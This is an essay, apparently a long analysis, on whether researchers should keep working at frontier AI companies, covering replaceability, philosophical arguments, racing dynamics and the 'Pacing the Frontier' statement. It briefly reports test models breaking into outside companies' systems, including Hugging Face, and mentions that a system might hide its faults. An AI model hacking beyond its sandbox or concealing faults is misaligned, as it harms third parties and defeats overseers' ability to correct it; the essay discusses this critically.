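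How much harder the good must be to replace than the harm depends on how harmful the work was to begin with. If the work does 5 units of harm and 2 of good, staying helps only if the fraction of the good that would be lost by leaving is more than two and a half times the fraction of the harm that would be avoided. In the middle row, the good is harder to replace than the harm (r_b is 0.2 and r_h is 0.6), but staying does more harm than good. With r_b at 0.2, staying breaks even when r_h is 0.68. An engineer who guesses that r_h is 0.75 when it is 0.6 will wrongly conclude that staying helps, and it is hard to believe that anyone can estimate a successor's contribution that precisely.

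The argument for staying is strongest when a replacement would do more harm than the person who left, which puts r_h above 1. If George's successor would do 20% more harm than George, r_h is 1.2, and with the same figures for the good, the net effect of staying is +2.6. Even if George did no good at all, staying would be worth +1, because he would keep a more dangerous person out of the job. But a less careful successor may also be less able, which would tend to reduce the harm. Someone who skips every safety test but takes twice as long to train a model could easily do less harm overall.

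The formula has no term for complicity or for what the researcher would do after leaving. If staying is worth +1.1 and a job testing models from outside would be worth +1.5, the researcher should take the other job. Carlsmith expects that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be for better work elsewhere, not because of the ethics of working at an AI company.

### How easily a company can replace someone

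80,000 Hours has often heard the replaceability argument, that someone else would do the work anyway, and thinks it is weak. Hiring is imperfect, but a company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the next candidate would. If the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. 80,000 Hours also sees high salaries and fast hiring as signs that companies are short of talent, so each extra person increases the amount of work done. It adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor.

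That last remark seems right as a warning against false precision, but it doesn't justify leaving replaceability out. Ignoring replaceability amounts to setting r_b and r_h to zero, which is also a guess, and probably a worse one.

The evidence of scarcity is thin and mostly indirect. 80,000 Hours last substantially revised its guide in August 2024, a long time ago in this industry. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. As a rival, he had reasons to make Meta look desperate, so the figure deserves some caution. Still, a company that offers anything close to that much must think the next candidate is much worse, or badly want to take the person away from a competitor. So r_h may be well below 1 for a handful of star researchers, but this doesn't show that it is for the many capable engineers whom nobody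 is trying to poach.

The effect of resigning also depends on where the replacement comes from. A company that loses a pretraining researcher may hire one from a rival, which then has its own vacancy to fill. The chain ends when a newcomer joins the field or a job stays empty. The resignation changes very little if newcomers are plentiful, but if skilled people are scarce, the field loses roughly one person's work. That loss may fall on a different company from the one the researcher left, so resigning from a reckless company could slow a careful one.

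These estimates may soon be out of date. In an interview recorded in May 2026 and summarised by Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, argued that AI research and development could be automated within a few years. A company might then replace a departing researcher with a model. The researcher's share of the harm would become easier to replace, because the company could run more copies, but their objections might become harder to replace if the copies do as they are told. On the formula, this strengthens the case for staying, but only for researchers who raise objections, and only while the company still listens to its human employees.

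80,000 Hours thinks some roles at frontier AI companies may be the best option for some of its readers, especially in safety research, information security, and designing company safety policies. But it says that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up progress towards very powerful AI. It endorses a rule of thumb, with room for exceptions, against such work while nobody knows how to build those systems safely. It tells people who take a job at one of these companies to be ready to leave if they conclude that the work is harmful.

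### What philosophers say about making no difference

Philosophers were arguing about the excuse long before Hinton used it. The standard starting point is Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover imagines a village where a hundred unarmed people are about to eat lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. Every bandit has clearly harmed someone. A week later they want to do it again, but some now have scruples, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit believes he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

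Glover concludes that we should divide the harm among the acts that cause it. If it takes a hundred acts like mine to produce a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it, and I can't treat my share as zero. This is a good answer to an engineer who says that one person's work on a training run with hundreds of staff is too small to matter.

The bandit story works less well as an answer to Hinton. The scrupulous bandit's excuse is that his contribution is tiny, while Hinton's is that somebody else would have done the work. To match Hinton's case, the story would need a hundred-and-first bandit outside the village, ready to eat any beans another bandit refuses. Refusing would then save no beans, and dividing the harm among the bandits wouldn't change that.

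Glover also discusses Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's statement in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. This principle applies to the extra bandit because it doesn't depend on results. It is close to the complicity view, and Glover was wary of it, since a person who cares most about avoiding personal wrongdoing may let other people be harmed as a result. A researcher who leaves a job to someone far more dangerous, just to avoid being involved, is open to that criticism. 80,000 Hours takes the milder position that there is a strong common-sense case against doing work you believe would be harmful overall, even if it would get done anyway.

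Derek Parfit offered another reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines two people shooting a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each killer can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong, so Parfit says that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act makes no difference by itself.

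This closely fits the situation of AI companies. If two companies are each about to build the same dangerous system, each can truthfully say that the other would build it anyway. Parfit's answer explains why the two companies together are acting wrongly. It is less help to one company, or one employee, who would gladly stop if the other did but cannot arrange it.

Carlsmith addresses this problem in a footnote. Some decision theorists would treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. On some theories, a party to such a dilemma should follow the policy it would want everyone who reasons the same way to follow, which seems to imply that Anthropic should stop. Carlsmith replies that the argument works only if the other parties' choices are correlated with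 one's own, and some companies say they will continue whatever anybody else does.

I don't think this fully justifies an individual's decision to stay. It may be impossible to influence the companies that would proceed regardless, but most people with doubts about their work have many colleagues who share those doubts and reason in much the same way. They may well all make the same choice, so even if each of a thousand people decides that resigning alone is pointless, their resignations together could have an effect.

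### When a company makes the argument

Companies reason in the same way about each other, but the formula then needs another term, because a company's presence changes what its rivals do. If a new competitor makes the others hurry, the harm from the extra speed would not have occurred without it, so none of that harm is replaceable. In the favourable case in the table, staying was worth +1.1. If the same figure applied to a whole company, and the company also caused 1.5 units of harm by making its rivals race, the total would fall to −0.4.

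Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that something like this has happened at Anthropic. He joined in October 2024 and left about three months before he published the letter in late November 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. He still thinks its founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. His complaint is that believing in one's own care makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that keep the company ahead, because if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for its lead.

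He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Later, he says, it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, as desirable. He also says it dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. In his view, Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers better models to learn from.

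The more original part of the letter concerns r_h, the share of the harm that others would cause anyway. Zarkesh argues that the more charitably Anthropic views its competitors, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds, which gives the company a reason to keep thinking them careless. He noticed the same tendency in himself, and says he didn't appreciate how strong it was until he had left. Coxon had said something similar about the company when he resigned.

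Zarkesh offers some evidence that the rivals are better than Anthropic assumes. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which companies normally guard closely. He calls this an olive branch because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He concedes that OpenAI may favour pacing development by that measure because doing so would suit OpenAI. One disclosure is weak evidence, and he does not give the estimate his case most needs, of how fast the rivals would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

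Amodei's defence is what he calls a "race to the top". He thinks that safety advances by a leading developer eventually spread to the others, according to *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. 80,000 Hours offers some support, saying that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar frameworks within about a year. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with important precedents on safety and transparency, and sees real value in a company being competitive enough to influence the industry. He doubts that this influence is working now, because it is hard for a company to lead by example after alienating those it hoped would follow.

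Carlsmith's defence rests on a comparison of the AI industry with and without Anthropic. He feels worse about the industry without it, though he notes that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He doesn't think this comparison settles whether to work there. He accepts that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, roughly, to strengthen whatever it does, but thinks a particular person's work can have an opposite effect large enough to outweigh this. He knows safety researchers at companies he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and believes they are right to work there.

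Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that being better than the competition doesn't show that a company is good enough. A place at the frontier is worth having only if the company will use it even when that requires sacrifice, and the record is mixed. Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that risked falling behind. Yet he also reports that Anthropic has recently delayed its next frontier pretraining run, brought in outside evaluators, and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. A company that had simply talked itself into racing would be unlikely to make those sacrifices.

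People who stay because someone else would do the work should want that to stop being true. If it is the only excuse for building superintelligence, an enforceable agreement that nobody builds it would remove the excuse. Carlsmith says he would support a good version of such an agreement. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even without one, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

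## The case that the work does more good than harm

Carlsmith and others who stay because someone else would do the work still think it is dangerous, but Yann LeCun does not. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for research on neural networks, spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist, and has since founded AMI Labs. He criticizes people who believe in the danger and keep building. The Decoder quotes him calling Dario Amodei "a doomer" who "keeps working on 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence). In LeCun's view, Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a superiority complex.

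LeCun therefore agrees with many of those who resign that a person who expects a catastrophe shouldn't help cause it, but he disagrees with them about the facts. Researchers who see no conflict in their work usually rely on some mix of four claims: that AI will bring enormous benefits in science and medicine, that catastrophic scenarios are too speculative to guide a career, that misuse is the fault of whoever misuses or deploys a system, and that more capable systems are easier to make safe and more useful for defense. Few people hold all four claims, and some of the claims are hard to reconcile with each other.

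### Benefits in medicine and science

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise fears of extinction from AI, also argues that the benefits of building superintelligence could justify the danger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and without some radical change they will eventually kill everyone now alive.

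His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

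This is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a gain of only 20 years, and replacing 1,400 with 60 in the same formula lowers the limit to 33%.

One researcher's work can only make superintelligence arrive slightly sooner or later, so the useful comparison is between the deaths that a delay would allow and the extinction risk it would remove. With 170,000 people dying each day, a year's delay would allow about 62 million deaths, or a little under 0.8% of eight billion people, if we generously assume that superintelligence would have prevented them all. On this rough count, waiting a year saves lives on balance if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

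Hubinger puts the risk above 10%. At that level, a year of safety work that removed a tenth of the risk would more than justify the delay. For someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand, a year's delay could not be worth it even if it removed all of the risk. The benefit argument can therefore justify hurrying only to people who already think the danger is small or that waiting would do little to reduce it.

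In Bostrom's models of timing, the best delay is often short or zero. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that choosing the best timeline would also require considering other factors.

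Bostrom's model counts only people who are already alive, so it leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises this omission and Bostrom's failure to mention consent. A heart patient agrees to an operation that risks only their own life, but Haggstrom thinks that building superintelligence should require the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population". Bostrom could fairly reply that a majority who refused would be denying treatment to a dying minority who wanted it, but that doesn't give a company the right to decide for both groups.

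The benefits may also depend less on capabilities research than its defenders suppose. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect advanced AI to be transformative, but they argue that people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and his co-authors want to find out how to make testing faster. A researcher who wants to cure diseases might do more good by working on faster testing than by making a general model better at everything.

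Some of the benefits don't require a dangerous system. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and can't hack into computers, earned two of its makers at Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Ending ageing, which Bostrom hopes for, probably requires a much more powerful system.

### Whether catastrophe is too speculative

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they write, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." They are replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI trained with anything like present methods would develop alien goals and kill everyone while pursuing them.

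Barnett and his co-founders complain that nothing anyone observes today could count against this theory. If a model is helpful, its critics can say it is only playing a role. By the same reasoning, a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence.

They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution, which gave humans tastes that nobody could have predicted. Evolution can change an animal's genes but not what the animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts all of a neural network's parameters. They therefore expect developers to get much closer to what they train for.

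Other sceptics attack different steps in the argument. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, presumes that machines will eventually be superintelligent, but says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how they would kill every person. LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly appear and dominate humanity (reported in 박 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the whole debate to the science fiction of the 1990s. That origin is weak evidence that the fears are wrong, because novelists sometimes predict correctly.

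These objections are strongest against the claim that disaster is nearly certain. Barnett and his colleagues argue persuasively that nobody has good grounds to say AI will definitely kill everyone. But a researcher doesn't need to be certain of disaster to have a reason to stop, any more than an engineer needs to be certain that a bridge will fall before closing it. An engineer, however, can base a 10% estimate on tested theories and earlier bridges, while Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement. A commenter on a forum copy of Barnett and his colleagues' essay objected to its insistence on empirical evidence alone. Researchers who wait for direct evidence of a fatal accident may get it too late.

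Some weaker evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when models under test broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face. In Forlini's (2026) *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable" and says the agents did what people asked, in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, also denies that the models rebelled, arguing that they carried on with a task because they couldn't reassess whether it still made sense.

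Both explanations may be right, but neither should reassure an employee much, because a preventable accident still happened and the same companies will have to contain stronger models. The incidents don't show that any AI wants to wipe out humanity. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But Barnett and his colleagues had written that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, and there is now a direct precedent for unauthorised hacking.

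LeCun's confidence also rests on a low opinion of current AI. Capacity quotes him telling Axios that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning". When he later spoke in Seoul, he made an exception for mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, because those two skills make up much of AI research. Many of the people he disagrees with fear AI that can do AI research more than any other kind.

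Scepticism about the danger also weakens the case for the largest benefits. A system that could end ageing within a few decades would have to be extraordinarily capable, so anyone who expects one soon can hardly dismiss its risks as science fiction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) avoids this inconsistency by comparing AI to electricity and the internet and rejecting both utopian and dystopian visions. Researchers who agree with this view can feel less uneasy about their work, but they can't also count on benefits as large as Bostrom's 1,400 years.

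LeCun thinks fear distorts judgement. He told Forlini that "paranoia" leads believers inside the laboratories to make poor decisions, and in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) he warned that talk of extinction was harming teenagers' mental health. Fear can make people reason badly, but so can a salary. LeCun told Axios not to listen to chief executives because they have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful, but LeCun has his own AI company and therefore an interest in making AI sound safe.

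### Who is responsible for misuse

A researcher may accept that people will misuse AI and still deny being responsible for it. This argument has some merit, because someone who invents a cheaper training method can't know everything that others will do with it, whereas a hospital or an army that deploys a model chooses the setting and can watch the results. LeCun warned in 2024, while opposing a safety bill in California, that holding developers liable for bad uses of products built on their technology would halt its development. After the Hugging Face break-in, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held "OpenAI management" responsible, as Forlini reports, which would also clear the company's ordinary researchers of responsibility.

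The philosopher Heather Douglas agrees that the person who misuses research is most to blame, but doesn't think this frees the researcher of responsibility. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, she argues that scientists are responsible for the uses they intend and for unintended ones that are "readily foreseeable". A scientist who never considers plausible harms is negligent, and one who recognises them and does nothing is reckless.

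Her main example is research that makes viruses more transmissible or more deadly. Locking up the virus in a laboratory doesn't stop others from using a published method to make it again. Scientists in this field therefore have to think about which projects to pursue and which results to publish, as well as how to secure their laboratories. Engineers who develop new training methods are in much the same position.

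"Readily foreseeable" has to mean more than "imaginable", because people can imagine a harmful use for almost anything. Douglas asks whether a harm is plausible, and she expects scientists to try to prevent it if it would be severe. What a researcher can foresee also changes over time. Redmon might have had an excuse for overlooking the military uses of an object detector when he first built one, but not after he had seen them. A team that trains a model to exploit software flaws today has no such excuse, and neither do most researchers at frontier companies, whose employers publish lists of the catastrophic harms they worry about.

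Foreseeing a harm doesn't automatically make the work wrong. Douglas says scientists must still ask whether the knowledge gained is worth the possible harm. She praises researchers working on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Some of them modelled how a change might spread beyond its target, then decided against particular deployments but kept working in the field. An AI researcher could similarly finish a project but restrict who may use the result.

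Once the harm is foreseeable, then, a researcher can't rely on the misuser's guilt alone and has to show that the benefits are large enough. The argument also fails when nobody has misused anything. No outsider turned OpenAI's agents against Hugging Face, and the company that deployed them was also the company that built them. (In interviews, AI researchers often shift responsibility to whoever uses their published work, but a researcher whose own employer runs the model has less room to do so.)

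### Whether more capable systems are safer

Engineers made cars and planes safer by finding out what went wrong in use and improving the next version. Barnett and colleagues think AI is becoming safer in the same way. They say language models became "dramatically more controllable" between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing them and fixing problems, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment. If this continues, capabilities research and safety research are hardly in conflict, because engineers need to build a system before they can find most of its faults.

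Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the method must eventually fail, because developers can correct a weak AI but would have to get it right on the first try with one strong enough to kill everybody. Barnett and his co-founders doubt that there is a sharp line between weak and strong. They point out that nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, but Microsoft can't take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which the systems can sometimes resist control but people can still notice problems and correct them.

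The break-ins of 2026 fit this picture fairly well, since people discovered them and had a chance to respond. But developers can learn from a failure only if they can see it and have time to act on it before they train the next model. A system might hide its faults, and a race between companies might leave too little time to fix them. A controllable system can also be unsafe. If LeCun is right that the agents did exactly what people asked of them, greater obedience wouldn't have kept them out of Hugging Face.

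LeCun said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided there are proper safety standards. His claim depends heavily on that condition. A regulator must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers, and outside investigators examine crashes. Frontier AI companies still write most of their own standards, so the comparison is a better argument for regulating them than for trusting them.

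More capable systems could also help with defence. Bostrom expects superintelligence to help counter new bioweapons and prevent wars. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them, although attackers can use it to find the same flaws. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, with much more attention to society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. This gives researchers a good reason to work on defences, but less reason to make the next model stronger and hope that defenders benefit most.

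In the most optimistic version of the argument, superintelligence would solve nearly all our other problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls for wider preparation and considers the objection that people need to work only on alignment now, because an aligned superintelligence could deal with everything else. But this argument still puts alignment first, so it supports safety research far more than speed.

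### Putting present harms first

Many critics of extinction warnings agree with LeCun that the scenarios are far-fetched but don't share his confidence that AI is good for the world. The linguist Emily Bender thinks talk of catastrophe draws attention away from "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Tech Policy Lab also lists privacy and chatbots' effect on mental health among her concerns.

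The science writer Philip Ball blames AI companies for the story that AI could cause human extinction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that they have set the terms of debate and encouraged the myth that only they can understand what they build. He thinks critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities. That is a useful warning to journalists, but a researcher deciding whether to resign still has to consider the probabilities, because a prediction that suits AI companies may also be true.

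Ball and Marcus have a stronger point about expertise. Training a model doesn't teach anyone how wars unfold or how institutions respond to a crisis. LeCun made a similar complaint about predictions of mass unemployment, saying Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market (Business Today, *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*, 2026). The same objection applies to computer scientists who are certain that society will cope.

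The sceptics disagree about what the warnings achieve. Marcus believes that each warning of extinction brings AI companies billions more in investment, and that the resulting concentration of power is dangerous in itself. LeCun told Forlini that such warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The warnings may attract investors and frighten everyone else, but nobody in this dispute offers data on either effect.

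Researchers who put present harms first refuse different projects from those who worry mainly about extinction. Someone in the latter group might turn down a pretraining job at a frontier company but see little wrong with a small facial recognition system, which poses no extinction risk. Someone who worries about surveillance and discrimination could easily make the opposite choice. Redmon's objections concerned present harms, as did those of the thousands of Google employees who protested in 2018, and in some cases resigned, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

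These refusals are based on harms that are easier to check than the risk of extinction. A researcher can find out whether police are using a face-matching system and whether it makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people, and can reconsider if the answer is reassuring. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, argue that scientists have a special responsibility to influence the technology because they are close to it. A researcher who sees real benefits alongside the present harms may meet that responsibility by choosing projects carefully instead of leaving the field.

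A developer that refuses dangerous work can still be replaced by another. According to the website Dear Hueman, the Pentagon expelled Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and replaced it with OpenAI.

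## The case for taking the decision out of researchers' hands

Unlike researchers who leave, stay or carry on with a clear conscience, a fourth group thinks the decision shouldn't be theirs. Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote in July 2026 that "democratic processes" should set the pace of AI progress, rather than individual laboratories. People can hold this view whether or not they think the work is dangerous, because they object to who decides.

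### Why the people doing the work shouldn't judge it

A company that wants to build a chemical plant beside a town usually needs permission from a public body, and residents can object before construction starts. The people an AI catastrophe would kill have no such chance to object. Some researchers treat this lack of consent as a reason to refuse the work, but it can also be a reason to want a public authority to decide. Nobody can ask eight billion people individually, and requiring unanimous consent would stop many useful activities. Governments accept some risks on the public's behalf, as when they approve an airliner or set a pollution limit, and voters in a democracy can remove them if they choose badly. A public authority could therefore give researchers legitimate permission, which they can't give themselves.

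It matters which public the authority answers to. The American government represents about 4% of the world's population, and a catastrophe would also harm people in other countries. This is one reason most proposals involve an international agreement.

Researchers and companies also have a stake in the answer. Courts don't let judges hear cases in which they have money at risk, even if they are honest, because nobody else could be sure of it. AI companies face the same suspicion when they ask for restraint. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that this smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer rivals. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sacks also said the companies feared lawsuits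 if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He may be wrong about Amodei's motives, but he could hardly have made this accusation against someone with no money in AI. A conflict of interest therefore makes a company less believable whether it wants to slow down or to race.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Even a company with excellent judgement might not be able to act on it. Axios applied the prisoner's dilemma to the whole industry in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Suppose companies A and B each choose between holding back and racing. Each cell below gives illustrative numbers for how good the outcome is, first for A and then for B.

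| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1. They would each get 3 if both held back.

An authority can change this by punishing whoever races. Suppose the penalty takes f off the racer's result. Since racing is worth 1 more than holding back in either column, any f above 1 makes holding back the better choice. But the authority won't catch everyone who races, and if it catches a fraction p of them, the average penalty is p × f, which must be more than 1. It must therefore catch more than half of them if the penalty is 2, but only more than a fifth if the penalty is 5. An authority that catches few racers can still deter racing if the penalties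 are heavy, but no penalty will deter anyone if the authority can't detect secret training runs.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme for getting companies into the top left cell. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They all resume once adequate precautions are in place. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the paper, 93% thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This agreement is encouraging but not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player can want everyone to pause and still gain by continuing while the others pause.

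The table may be too pessimistic. It gives a company the highest payoff for racing while its rival holds back, which is odd if the people running the company think that racing might kill them too. If each company values that outcome at 2 instead of 4, it prefers to hold back when the other does, because 3 is better than 2, and races only if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The companies no longer need anyone to punish them for racing, but each still needs good evidence about what the other is doing.

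Companies also choose repeatedly whether to race. If A races this month, B can respond next month, and the prospect of retaliation can sustain cooperation for a long time. This works less well when a company thinks recursive self-improvement would put it permanently ahead, because it then has little reason to worry about what its rivals do afterwards.

Neither version of the game includes the public. Two companies might agree to slow down, which could protect everyone, or to skip an expensive safety test, which would benefit only them. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals for this sort of reason. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*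 (Scripps News, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. A public authority could make such an agreement lawful and would also be accountable to people outside the companies.

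### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow frontier development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the governance and technical "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

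GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic staff, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the list had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it (The Decoder, *Frontier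 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

Most employees didn't sign. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures on the first evening by LinkedIn's staff numbers and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These percentages are a poor measure of what researchers think. The signatories include recruiters and salespeople, the staff numbers presumably include them too, and an employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their job or never opened the email.

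The signatories did not ask any company to stop or slow down at that point. They proposed no law, named no danger that should trigger a slowdown, and did not say who would decide when to begin one. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later, with a third party's support.

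This vagueness attracted signers with widely differing views. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly handled slowdown could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned one would be better than a panicked one. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

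Mowshowitz thinks the wording was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatures. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called it progress but objected to its mild opening, in which the signatories wrote that a good outcome from AI "is not guaranteed". He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a modest or an overwhelming chance of collapsing, "it'd be closed immediately".

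The statement is best read as a request for an authority that the signatories lack. Engineers control only their own labour, so they can't make a company stop. Amodei controls one company, and even he signed a statement that no company could safely slow down by itself. Sacks later told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", and he was right that they can restrain themselves. OpenAI paused some of its model training after the Hugging Face break-in, but neither OpenAI nor Amodei's company can make the other stop.

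Some people signed to show others that they wanted to slow down. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the different laboratories all see that the others want to slow down too. This is an assurance game, and if Klingner is right about what these people want, publishing the names was useful even if the US government ignored the request.

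Signing didn't commit anyone to a particular choice about their own job. Coxon's name is on the launch-day list, and he resigned six weeks later. Hubinger and Carlsmith also signed, and stayed. Swante Scholz of Google publicly worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe much more likely, but a researcher who shared that worry still had to decide whether to stay in their job.

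### What biologists did in 1974

Biologists once asked for an authority over their own work and got one. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. They feared that common bacteria might carry antibiotic-resistance genes or tumour-virus genes out of the laboratory and into people. They asked colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and consider guidelines.

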